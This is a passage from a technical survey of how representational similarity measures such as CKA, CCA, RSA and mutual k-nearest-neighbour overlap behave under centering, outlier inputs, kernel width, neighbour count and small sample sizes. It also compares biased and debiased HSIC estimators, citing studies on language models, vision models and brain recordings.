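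Normalizing again after centering can reverse a conclusion. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, reanalyzed 293 short stories from an experiment in which some writers received an idea from an AI system. Under three text encoders, stories by writers with one AI idea were more alike than those by writers without help, by 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations. After the embeddings were centered on the pooled mean and rescaled to unit length, the AI-assisted stories appeared less alike under all three encoders, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations. These stories lay closer to the pooled mean, so centering left them with short vectors, and rescaling magnified the small differences between them. When similarity was measured by squared distance to the group's center, which centering cannot change, the AI-assisted stories were again more alike.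 This analysis measures similarity within a group of texts instead of between two networks, but cosine-based RSA on centered data applies the same two steps.

Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, report another change of sign. They asked whether a code model represents Python as a hub that other programming languages resemble. Python's apparent closeness rose with the ratio of the two programs' lengths when measured by the cosine between averaged token states (a standardized coefficient of +0.86), but fell when measured by linear CKA on matched tokens (−0.37). Averaging over more tokens shrinks whatever is specific to each token and keeps the shared mean, which explains the first result. Linear CKA avoids this effect, they note, because it compares the token states without averaging them. They also say, incorrectly, that CKA is invariant to invertible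 linear maps. With the RV coefficient, an older statistic that equals linear CKA on centered data, the standardized coefficient was +0.51. If both measures used the same tokens, some difference in preprocessing must explain the gap, and centering is an obvious candidate.

### Standardizing features and very large dimensions

Standardizing divides each neuron's centered responses by their standard deviation. This doesn't affect CCA, but it can change CKA and Procrustes similarity a lot. Suppose two networks share one neuron with a standard deviation of 50, and each also has 2,000 unit-variance neurons that are unrelated to all the others. With many inputs, linear CKA is 50⁴/(50⁴ + 2,000), or 0.9997, and Procrustes similarity is 50²/(50² + 2,000), or 0.56. After standardizing, both fall to 1/2,001.

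A drawback of standardizing is that the result then depends on which axes the neurons lie along. If a rotation first spreads the large signal evenly over all 2,001 neurons, every neuron has the same variance, so standardizing only changes the overall scale and CKA stays at 0.9997. Standardizing also amplifies neurons whose activity is mostly noise. It makes sense when individual neurons are meaningful and their scales are arbitrary, for example because they were recorded in different units, but less sense when the analyst wants a measure that ignores rotation.

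Real language models have dimensions like the one in this example. Timkey and van Schijndel showed in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) that a few "rogue dimensions" can dominate cosine similarity. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a handful of coordinates reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, at a single token position and with nearly the same value for every input text. Centering removes these huge values if the analyst samples only that position, because they are almost constant there. If the sample mixes positions, a few rows lie far from the others, and subtracting the mean does not reduce that distance.

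The size of the problem varies between model families. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with large activations in the middle layers, one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers, while models whose activations grew gradually needed hundreds of components. A CKA ranking that includes both kinds of model may partly reflect which ones have massive activations.

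Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastOPD*, examined how channels with large activations affect CKA. Linear CKA between middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B reached 0.99, although the smaller model scored 24.5 on a mathematics test and the larger one 82.9. Most pairs of middle layers scored about 0.98, so CKA hardly distinguished between them. When the researchers removed the 1% of channels with the largest average activation (20 in one model and 25 in the other), the best-matching layers moved closer to the same relative depth, but the match between the last layers remained weak, at 0.38.

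Removing such channels can discard more than noise. When Yang and colleagues left them out of a training objective that pulled the smaller model's states towards the larger one's, the final test score fell from 11.3 to 5.6. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* also cites evidence that models can get worse without them. A comparison without these channels measures only how the remaining channels arrange the inputs.

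### Moving a subset of the inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when some inputs move and the rest stay put. Start with a centered matrix X and make a copy. In the copy, leave a subset S in place, containing a fraction ρ of the inputs, and move every other input a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between X and the copy approaches

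[ρ/(1 − ρ)] · (‖m‖² / average of ‖x‖²) · √PR

where m is the mean response in S, the average runs over all inputs, and PR is the participation ratio (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², an estimate of how many components carry substantial variance. The direction of the move does not appear in the formula. Once c is large, the copy's centered Gram matrix records little except which inputs moved, and the limit measures how well that division into two groups matches the geometry of X.

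A single outlier is the extreme case. After centering, moving every input but one is equivalent to moving that one in the opposite direction, so ρ = 1/n. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 25 and an outlier that began at a typical distance from the mean, the limit is 5/9,999, or about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved relative to one another.

Davari and colleagues also proved that if a flat boundary separates the two groups, there is a direction in which one group can be moved any distance c without changing the boundary or the margin. They tested this on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 images at the last layer before the output. When they moved one class without crossing the boundaries of a linear classifier, CKA between the original and moved versions fell towards zero, but the classifier still labelled over 90% of the images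 correctly in both. Moving a single image had a similar effect, though only at much larger distances.

In a simpler test, they drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube. CKA quickly dropped below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. CKA with an RBF kernel also dropped, except when the kernel width was very small.

The limit can also be high. If the two groups are tight clusters of equal size, the separation between them already accounts for nearly all the variance in X, and CKA stays near 1 however far apart they move. Davari and colleagues argue that the second factor is usually small because training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, keeps responses small. This argument is weak because the factor is a ratio, so shrinking all the responses leaves it unchanged, but the outlier result does not depend on the argument.

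In other experiments, they changed the networks themselves. They retrained a network to match its original outputs while pushing the CKA between its layers towards a chosen pattern. The original accuracy was 85.9%. It was 85.4% after they raised the CKA between the first and last layers, 85.5% after they raised it between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it between all layers. They could also make the table of CKA scores resemble a Christmas tree or a goblin, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. When they gave wide ResNet-34 networks the CKA pattern of a narrow one, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. In one retrained network, part of a single class had moved far from the other images, although the objective did not require this.

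These experiments show that CKA can change without a matching change in accuracy, but ordinary training does not optimize CKA. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that many applications may never meet these transformations, and they urge most caution when it is unknown how a model was produced. Massive activations are a more practical concern because they arise in ordinary training, and they can make CKA misleadingly low or high. An outlier in only one of two networks drives CKA towards 0, but if the same few inputs are extreme outliers in both, CKA approaches 1 regardless of how the networks represent the other inputs. Davari and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith that a few dominant images caused the high CKA between the later layers of large networks.

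Some researchers now remove the dominant directions before comparing representations. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which cites Davari and coworkers, drops the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing CKA. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) removes leading principal components before RSA to test whether a few of them carry the result. Running the analysis with and without this step is more informative than settling on one number of dimensions to remove, because that number is a choice, like the threshold in SVCCA.

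### High-variance directions after centering

Centering removes only the mean, so a score can still depend on a few directions with high variance. In the Reddit comments that Liu and Shu analyzed with the encoder DeBERTa, the leading direction accounted for 99.9% of the average cosine before centering. After centering, the leading direction accounted for 56% and the next four for another 29%. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) describes the same weakness in image networks, where removing principal components barely changes CKA until the largest ones are removed. Debiasing does not solve this problem either. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, a brain study that used an unbiased HSIC estimator, attributes the higher CKA scores in one visual area to dominant components.

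The dominant variance in a representation may carry no signal. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations that are identical except for strong, irrelevant noise spread over many neurons in one of them. It shows that linear CKA falls to roughly √(k/n) at most, where k is the number of signal dimensions and n is the number of inputs. With a three-dimensional signal and 300 inputs, this bound is 0.1, even though both networks contain the whole signal and both matrices are centered.

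## Kernel width and the number of neighbours

Linear CKA scores depend mostly on the broad layout of a representation, such as the separation of animals from vehicles. An analyst can examine finer structure, such as which photographs of dogs lie closest together, by adjusting the width σ of the RBF (Gaussian) kernel in CKA or the neighbour count k in mKNN.

### How the kernel width selects distances

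The Gaussian kernel gives two inputs at squared distance D the value exp(−D/2σ²). Kornblith and colleagues set σ as a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so multiplying all of a network's responses by 10 leaves the score unchanged. In the same unit, a pair at half the median distance and a pair at the median distance get these values:

| σ | Pair at half the median distance | Pair at the median distance | Ratio |
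|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.000004 | 11,800 |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.044 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 1.02 |

At σ = 0.2, only unusually close pairs have a value visibly above zero, and the kernel treats all other pairs as equally dissimilar. Williams (2025) describes the same effect in terms of RSA: CKA with this kernel compares distances that rise at first and then level off as points move farther apart, and the width sets how steeply they rise.

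With a very wide kernel, CKA becomes linear CKA. When D/2σ² is small, exp(−D/2σ²) is close to 1 − D/2σ², so the Gram matrix is approximately a table of ones minus the table of squared distances divided by 2σ². Double centering removes the ones. It also turns the squared distances into −2 times the centered inner products, as in the equivalence between RSA and CKA. What remains is

HKH ≈ HXXᵀH / σ²

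and the factor 1/σ² cancels when CKA divides by the norms. Alvarez, in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proves that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². The proof needs centering, because otherwise the ones dominate. In Alvarez's counterexample, with two inputs and no centering, the linear score is 3/√14, or 0.80, while the Gaussian score is 1 at every width.

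The width σ needed for near-linear behaviour depends on the data. Alvarez defines the eccentricity ρ of a representation as its largest distance between two inputs divided by its median distance. If σ is at least ρ/2, the gap between Gaussian and linear CKA is at most a constant times (ρ/σ)², with the same constant for all representations. In high-dimensional data, distances tend to be nearly equal, so ρ is close to 1 and a σ of several median distances gives nearly linear CKA. An outlier 20 median distances from the other inputs raises ρ to 20 or more, so the bound guarantees near-linear behaviour only at much larger widths.

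A later paper, Alvarez (2026), *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, traces the result to geometry. The Gaussian kernel implicitly places the inputs in a new space, where the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2exp(−D/2σ²), with D their original squared distance and σ the kernel width. For a wide kernel this is about D/σ², so the new arrangement is roughly a shrunken copy of the original. The paper also shows that principal components computed in the new space converge to the ordinary ones as the kernel widens.

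Kornblith and colleagues found that Gaussian and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments. The limit does not explain this, because their widths were fractions of the median distance and ρ is never below 1. The agreement may not hold for networks other than those they tested.

At the other extreme, a very narrow kernel gives any two networks an ordinary CKA score near 1, even if one is trained and the other is untrained. As σ goes to 0, the kernel value of every pair of distinct inputs goes to 0, while each input's value with itself stays at 1. Both Gram matrices therefore approach the identity matrix, and CKA approaches 1. Debiased CKA leaves out the diagonal, so the closest pair of inputs in each network comes to outweigh all the others. The score then tends to 1 if the same pair is closest in both networks and to about 0 if it is not.

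### How many images a narrow kernel needs

Narrow kernels also need more data to give stable scores. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models and, in an appendix, computed CKA between them on subsets of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The subsets had 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 images per class. For most versions of CKA, including the linear one, the scores settled at about 10 images per class, or 10,000 in total. With σ = 0.2, they settled at about 30 per class. Across 500 random subsets, tested on six of the models, the scores at σ = 0.2 still varied slightly more with 30,000 images than linear CKA scores did with 10,000.

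They attribute this to the fine details of particular images, which affect a local measure more. If the estimator keeps the diagonal, the formula gives another possible reason. The diagonal adds about n to the sum that compares the two Gram matrices, whatever the networks have learned, while the pairs of different inputs contribute in proportion to n². When only a few pairs are close enough to count, n has to be large before they outweigh the diagonal.

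The width also changed one of the study's conclusions. The study measured how consistent a group of models is by computing CKA for every pair on two datasets and correlating the two lists of scores. Under linear CKA, models trained on the standard ImageNet were more consistent than models trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with 21,843 classes. Under σ = 0.2, the ImageNet-21k models were more consistent. The study's main finding, that the training objective matters more than architecture or model size, held under both kernels.

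The researchers suggest that ImageNet-21k's more fine-grained classes force a model to represent finer detail. This is plausible, but the two groups also differ in other ways. The ImageNet-21k models are all transformers trained with class labels, while the other group includes many convolutional networks and models trained without labels. The change of kernel caused the flip, since the models were the same in both analyses, but it is uncertain why the change affected the two groups differently.

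The same comparison at σ = 0.4 gave results much closer to those of linear CKA. Describing a Gaussian kernel as "local" is therefore not very informative unless its width is also given.

### The chance baseline of mKNN

The chance baseline of mKNN is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. For each input, mKNN lists the k nearest of the n − 1 other inputs in each network's representation and computes the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. If the two representations are unrelated, the second list is a random selection of the other inputs. Each neighbour in the first list then has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being in the second, which is therefore the expected fraction of shared neighbours.

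The number of neurons d does not appear because every list has exactly k entries, although a wider layer can change which inputs are on it. The result holds even if a few inputs are neighbours of almost everything, provided the analyst creates the unrelated pair by shuffling which input in one network is matched with which in the other.

The baseline grows with k. At k = n − 1, every neighbour list contains all the other inputs, so any two networks score 1. Raw mKNN scores at different values of k are therefore not comparable, even on the same inputs.

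### Why k and n cannot be set separately

The ten nearest neighbours of an input are the closest 1% of the data when there are 1,024 inputs, and the closest 0.001% when there are a million. For a fixed k, the neighbour boundary, which is the distance to the k-th nearest input, shrinks as the number of inputs n grows. If the data vary in m independent directions around an input, the number of inputs within a distance r grows as rᵐ, so the boundary is proportional to (k/n)^(1/m). With ten directions, a thousandfold increase in n halves this distance.

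Suppose the inputs fall into 100 categories of equal size. Two networks both place each category in its own tight cluster, but their arrangements within the clusters are unrelated. An input's k nearest neighbours then all come from its own category, which has n/100 − 1 other members, so the overlap between the two networks is k/(n/100 − 1) on average.

| Inputs n | Overlap at k = 10 | Overlap at k = n/200 |
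|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |

The networks are the same in every row. If k is fixed as n grows, the measure goes from comparing how the networks group items into categories to comparing which items they place closest together within a category. Keeping k/n fixed prevents this change.

When a Gaussian kernel's σ is set to a fraction of the median distance, adding inputs from the same source hardly changes σ, because the median hardly moves. The extra inputs therefore make the score more precise while the scale of the comparison stays the same.

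### From a thousand image-text pairs to millions

*Back into Plato's Cave* kept the 1,024 captioned images of Huh and colleagues as queries but searched for neighbours in larger collections, first about a million captioned images from Wikipedia and then 15 million from the web. The average cosine similarity between a query and its ten nearest neighbours rose from 0.717 in the small set to 0.888 in the set of a million for the vision model DINOv2, and from 0.400 to 0.701 for the language model OpenLLaMA. In the small set, many nearest neighbours were only loosely related to the query because nothing closer was available.

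The overlap between these two models at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. At k = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. It stayed stable when k grew with the collection, at k = n/100. The paper gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same model of car. Both neighbours are reasonable, but mKNN counts them as a mismatch.

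How much the trend with language-model ability weakened depended on k in the same way. With a million pairs and k = 10, the differences between language models became so small that the paper describes the trend in one place as strongly weakened and in another as gone. The trend returned at k = n/100, or 10,000 neighbours. The trend reported by Huh and colleagues is therefore evidence that better language models share more coarse structure with vision models, but not that they agree more on close neighbours.

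The paper also checked whether mKNN falls for every pair of models when the collection grows. Two models of the same kind, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA or two vision models, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. The low image-text overlap therefore reflects a real difference in how the models order very similar items, since a large collection does not by itself force the score towards zero.

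The low overlap is still far above chance. For k = 10 and n = 15 million, the baseline is about 0.0000007, so 0.008 is roughly 12,000 times chance (the paper gives about 800, which would be right for a million inputs). At 1,024 pairs, the ratio was only 14. In the example with 100 categories, the ratio stays near 100 however large n is, so a ratio in the thousands suggests that the models share more than a small set of broad categories. Near-duplicate images may account for some of this, since the paper reports that most of the remaining matches inspected were duplicates the filter had missed. The paper also argues that a high ratio does not amount to convergence, because identical representations would agree at every scale.

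A separate test on ImageNet, using long captions, gives less support to the idea that vision and language models disagree mainly about fine detail. Within single classes, RSA between vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of the level between vision models. For the class averages, it was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this measure, the gap is proportionally similar within classes and between them.

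### The crossing law and tests at fixed k/n

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the fall in overlap comes at least partly from the change of scale. Their argument rests on a result they call the crossing law.

Suppose a boundary at distance θ around an input in the second network excludes A of the input's k nearest neighbours from the first network and encloses B other inputs. It then encloses k − A + B inputs in total. If A = B, these are the input's k nearest neighbours in the second network, so A neighbours have been replaced. Moving the boundary inward raises A and lowers B, and moving it outward does the reverse, so the number of replaced neighbours always lies between A and B.

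For inputs drawn independently at random, Shi and colleagues show that there is a boundary at which A and B have the same expected value, κ. The expected number of replaced neighbours differs from κ by at most √(κ/2), so

1 − overlap ≈ κ/k

The loss of overlap depends on how many inputs lie near the neighbour boundary and how far the second network shifts them across it. When the number of inputs n grows and the number of neighbours k stays the same, the boundary lies closer to the input whose neighbours are being counted, so smaller differences in distance between the two networks can move another input across it.

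The effect of increasing n on the overlap depends on how the two networks differ at short distances. Shi and colleagues conjecture that, at fixed k, the overlap goes to 1 if the networks agree locally up to a change of scale, to a constant between 0 and 1 if one is a smooth distortion of the other, and to 0 if the second network separates inputs that the first places arbitrarily close together. By the same reasoning, they predict a stable overlap for large n when k/n is fixed. They derive this heuristically but have no proof.

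The test data were nested sets of n = 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. From the smallest set to the largest, the median overlap at k = 10 neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 for 15 pairs of a vision and a language model. Each doubling of n multiplied the overlap by about 0.67 for these pairs, compared with 0.86 for pairs of different vision models and 0.99 for copies of one language model trained from different random seeds. For unrelated networks the factor would be 0.5. The decline therefore depends on which models are compared, which agrees with the controls in *Back into Plato's Cave*.

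Changing k and n in proportion had little effect on the overlap. At the same k/n, the medians for k = 100 were within 4% of those for k = 10, while those for k = 1 differed by up to 19%. Shi and colleagues then set a tolerance in advance and tested 15 new pairs, with models built to represent whole sentences in place of the language models. Again the overlap fell as n grew at fixed k, from 0.105 to 0.013 at k = 10, and it depended almost entirely on k/n for k of 10 and 100. Some of this stability is trivial, because at k = 100 and n = 256 the overlap expected by chance is already 0.39, and the original image-text pairs scored only 1.1 times that.

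The level of overlap also depends on the choice of layer. Using the vision model's last layer instead of a middle one raised the median image-text overlap at k = 10 and n = 1,024 from 0.043 to 0.144. Overlap still fell as n grew, but it remained nearly stable when k/n was held fixed.

These tests support k/n as the right description of scale, but they do not confirm that the crossing law can predict scores. Shi and colleagues planned to test its predictions of the overlap at new values of n, but did not run the test because no method they tried for estimating the necessary quantities passed a preliminary check. In an informal comparison, the law predicted that image-text overlap would fall much more slowly than it did. Its error term is also large for small k. When nearly all neighbours change, √(κ/2)/k is about 0.22 at k = 10, which is larger than the image-text overlaps.

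The two papers agree on most of the measurements, including that image-text overlap falls at fixed k and is nearly stable at fixed k/n. The values 0.135 and 0.008 describe agreement at different scales, so the fall from one to the other does not mean that two models become less alike when someone adds photographs. But 0.008 is still low for its scale, since models of the same kind agree far more closely on the same collections. In the million-pair comparison, the trend with language-model ability is weak or absent among the closest 0.001% of inputs and present among the closest 1%. Shi and colleagues propose measuring such trends at several values of k/n, which would show the scales at which agreement increases.

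## Too few inputs for the number of dimensions

Adding inputs changes the scale at which mKNN compares two networks. It doesn't change the scale for CCA and CKA, but with too few inputs, they give high scores to networks that have nothing in common. The number of inputs they need depends on the number of neurons.

### CCA returns 1 once d reaches n

After centering, a neuron's responses to n inputs sum to zero, so they lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. If n − 1 of a network's neurons have linearly independent responses, weighted sums of them can produce every pattern in that space. CCA therefore finds n − 1 perfect matches between any two such networks and returns 1, even if one network's responses are random numbers. Linear regression fails in the same way, because it predicts each network's responses perfectly from the other's.

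More inputs would solve the problem, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has images. For example, a layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 positions has 65,536 neurons, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

CCA scores are too high well before the number of neurons reaches the number of inputs, n. If two networks have d₁ and d₂ neurons, with d₂ the larger number, and their activations are independent Gaussian noise, the mean squared canonical correlation is d₂/(n − 1) on average. With 1,000 neurons in each network, that is 0.10 for 10,000 inputs and 0.50 for 2,000. Once d₁ + d₂ exceeds n − 1, some of the correlations equal exactly 1 because two subspaces of that size must overlap. With 1,000 inputs and 600 neurons per network, 201 of the 600 correlations equal 1. SVCCA lowers this baseline but doesn't remove it, because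 the number of components kept takes the place of the number of neurons.

### The chance baseline of linear CKA

The chance baseline of linear CKA also rises with d, although it does not reach 1 at d = n. The derivation assumes that all entries of X and Y are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and it ignores the one dimension that centering removes. For centered data, linear CKA is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

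Each entry of XᵀY is the inner product of two unrelated columns, and its square is n on average. There are d₁d₂ entries, so the numerator averages nd₁d₂. In XᵀX, the d₁ diagonal entries are the squared lengths of columns, and the square of such an entry averages n(n + 2). The other d₁(d₁ − 1) entries are inner products of different columns, so their squares again average n. Adding these up gives

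‖XᵀX‖² ≈ d₁n(n + 2) + d₁(d₁ − 1)n = d₁n(n + d₁ + 1)

and the same holds for Y with d₂. The baseline is therefore

CKA of unrelated data ≈ √( d₁/(n + d₁ + 1) · d₂/(n + d₂ + 1) )

For large matrices, a ratio of averages is close to the average of the ratio. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated two unrelated Gaussian representations with 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions and got a CKA of 0.976, the value the formula gives.

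| Inputs n | Width d₁ | Width d₂ | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.98 |

With 1,000 inputs, an unrelated network of 4,000 neurons looks more similar to X than an unrelated network of 1,000 neurons does, and it can even look more similar than a related one. Suppose X and Y both have 1,000 neurons, and each neuron of Y shares 20% of its variance with one neuron of X. Their CKA is about 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.50, or 0.60, below the unrelated wide network's 0.63. The wide network scores higher than Y whenever Y shares less than about 26% of its variance with X. With 10,000 inputs, Y scores higher in the same example, at 0.27 compared with 0.16 for the wide network.

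Real networks usually have a lower baseline than this formula gives, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. If an analyst shuffles which row of X goes with which row of Y, the average CKA over all possible shuffles is exactly

√(PR(X) · PR(Y)) / (n − 1)

where PR is the participation ratio, the estimate of how many components carry substantial variance. As *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) explains for the RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA, this quantity ranges from 1 when all columns are perfectly correlated to the number of columns when they are all uncorrelated. Two networks with 4,000 neurons each but a participation ratio of 25 have a baseline of only 0.025 at n = 1,000. The number of neurons alone therefore does not show how large the problem is.

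### Why the diagonal causes the bias

The excess comes from comparing each input with itself. In the Gaussian example, a diagonal entry of the Gram matrix XXᵀ is the squared length of one response, about d₁. The other entries are inner products of unrelated responses, so they scatter around zero with a typical size of √d₁. When CKA multiplies the two Gram matrices entry by entry, the off-diagonal products have random signs and largely cancel. The n diagonal products are all positive, so the numerator is about nd₁d₂.

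These diagonal products don't show whether the networks agree, since every input resembles itself in any network. Their influence grows with d because the diagonal entries grow in proportion to d, while the other entries grow only in proportion to √d. Their influence shrinks as n grows, as it does with a narrow Gaussian kernel.

Procrustes similarity has a related problem. If the number of inputs n stays fixed while both widths grow, both Gram matrices approach multiples of the identity matrix, so after rescaling, one representation is nearly a rotation of the other.

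### Three estimators of HSIC

The usual formula for HSIC, which Arthur Gretton and coworkers proposed in 2005, is biased because it includes the diagonal. *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* (Song, Smola and colleagues, 2007) derived an estimator without this bias. HSIC is defined by combining averages over two, three and four separately drawn inputs, and this estimator never uses the same input twice within a term of an average. *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) proposed the low-bias version.

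In the table, K̃ and L̃ are the Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, 1 is a column of n ones, and tril keeps the entries below the diagonal.

| Estimator | Formula for HSIC | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gretton and coworkers | tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)² | Of order 1/n |
| Song and colleagues | [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3)) | None |
| Lange and colleagues | 2 · ⟨tril(HKH), tril(HLH)⟩ / (n(n − 3)) | Of order 1/n² |

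Debiased CKA uses the second formula for all three HSIC terms: HSIC(K, L), HSIC(K, K) and HSIC(L, L). In Tang and colleagues' simulation, this change lowered the score for the unrelated data from 0.976 to 0.001.

Software often computes the second formula in another way, which Gábor Székely and Maria Rizzo published in 2014. It sets the diagonal of K to zero and replaces every other entry by

Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + S/((n − 1)(n − 2))

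where rᵢ is the sum of row i of K̃ and S is the sum of all its entries. After the same step for L, the inner product of the two tables divided by n(n − 3) equals the estimator of Song and colleagues. Debiased CKA is therefore the cosine between two tables, and it always lies between −1 and 1.

Lange and colleagues designed their version because they treat representations as points on a sphere, which requires HSIC to be an inner product. They state that the estimator of Song and colleagues cannot be written as an inner product, but it can be with the modified centering.

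The bias of their own version is small when n is large, but "of order 1/n²" assumes that d stays fixed. Ordinary centering spreads part of the diagonal over the other entries, shifting each of them by about −d/n. For two unrelated Gaussian representations of width d, the resulting CKA is about d/(n² + d). With the 1,000 images they used and a width of 8,192, that is 0.008. With 200 inputs it is 0.17, much better than 0.98 but still well above zero.

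### Averaging over small batches

The choice of estimator matters even more when a dataset is too large for the computer's memory. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, divided the inputs into batches of 256, computed the unbiased HSIC terms in each batch, averaged each term over all batches, and only then formed the ratio:

minibatch CKA = mean HSIC(K, L) / √(mean HSIC(K, K) · mean HSIC(L, L))

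They went through the test set ten times with different batches and proved that the result converges to the value for the whole dataset. With the ordinary HSIC formula, the bias would depend on the batch size, and more batches would not reduce it. For two unrelated Gaussian representations with 4,096 neurons each, batches of 256 would give a baseline of 0.94 regardless of the total number of images.

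Their main finding was that many consecutive layers in wide or deep networks had very similar representations, a pattern they call block structure. The unbiased terms were important here because ordinary CKA on small batches would have raised the scores in wide networks even without this pattern. A network of fixed width also developed the block structure when they trained it on less data, which is further evidence against an artefact of width. They traced the block structure to a single dominant principal component that the layers pass on, and removing that component nearly eliminated the pattern.

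*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) processes 25,000 inputs in blocks but joins the blocks before applying the estimator. The representations have 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions, so the bias of ordinary CKA would be at most about 0.08 for Gaussian data. The paper still uses debiased CKA and reports scores of at most 0.00054 for shuffled pairs.

### Brain recordings with more voxels than images

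Brain studies often have few inputs because each image takes up scanner time. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how this affects comparisons between brains and networks. They began with matrices of random numbers, all with 1,024 rows, and compared one that had 1,024 columns with others that had between 10 and 250,000. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. The baseline formula gives a rise from 0.07 to 0.71. It goes no higher because the first matrix always has 1,024 columns, and CKA between random matrices approaches 1 only when both are very wide.

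Murphy and colleagues then used recordings from THINGS, a public collection of brain responses to photographs of objects. The functional MRI (fMRI) data came from three people and 720 images, one per object class. The magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which record magnetic fields outside the head, came from three people and 1,854 images, with 39 sensors over the back of the head. They compared both datasets with the layers of two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. As controls, they repeated each comparison with random numbers of the same shape in place of the brain data, and again with the brain responses shuffled so that they no longer matched the right images.

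| Brain data | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | High | About zero |
| Shuffled fMRI, primary visual cortex | Nearly as high as in the true order | About zero |
| fMRI in the true order, primary visual cortex | Slightly above shuffled | Small but positive |
| MEG in the true order | Same as shuffled | About zero |

Only the fMRI alignment remained after debiasing, and only in some brain regions. It was clearest in the early visual areas V1, V2 and V3. In the left parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes, ordinary CKA was almost the same for true and shuffled data, and debiased CKA showed no alignment. In a further test, the scores for V1 gradually fell as more of the images were shuffled. The scores for the place area did not change, as one would expect if they had never depended on the images.

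Debiasing also changed which layers matched which regions. Ordinary CKA between V1 and the network layers rose towards the later layers of both networks, even for shuffled data. Debiased CKA recovered the pattern found in earlier research, in which early visual regions resemble early layers and later regions resemble later layers. An analyst who used only ordinary CKA could have concluded that V1 is most like the late layers.

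The size of a region can also distort comparisons. V1 had 997 voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) on average, and the left fusiform face area had 112. For random data of these sizes and 720 images, the baseline formula gives V1 a score about twice as high as the face area's with any given layer.

Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA responds to a general pattern in brain data, because shuffled recordings scored differently from random numbers. The average over shuffles explains this difference more simply. Shuffling the rows leaves the participation ratio of the recordings unchanged, so the chance level stays the same. Random numbers have a higher participation ratio than real voxels, whose responses are correlated, and therefore a higher chance level. Murphy and colleagues also tried giving each random voxel the mean and standard deviation of a real one, but this does not restore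 the correlations, and the results did not change.

The MEG score from ordinary CKA with the inputs in their true order was not evidence of alignment, however high it was. But this does not show that the networks and the brain signals are unrelated. Murphy and colleagues used one way of preprocessing the signals, and they expect alignment to be easier to detect in less noisy data.

### When debiasing changes the result for language models

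*Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) used CKA as a training target, training blocks of the language model GPT-2 Small to match blocks of the larger GPT-2 Large. Before training, ordinary CKA between the random blocks and the trained ones was already 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement. Plots of the Gram matrices for batches of 256 examples showed a few very large values, which came from comparing inputs with themselves. The researchers switched to the unbiased estimator for this pair of models.

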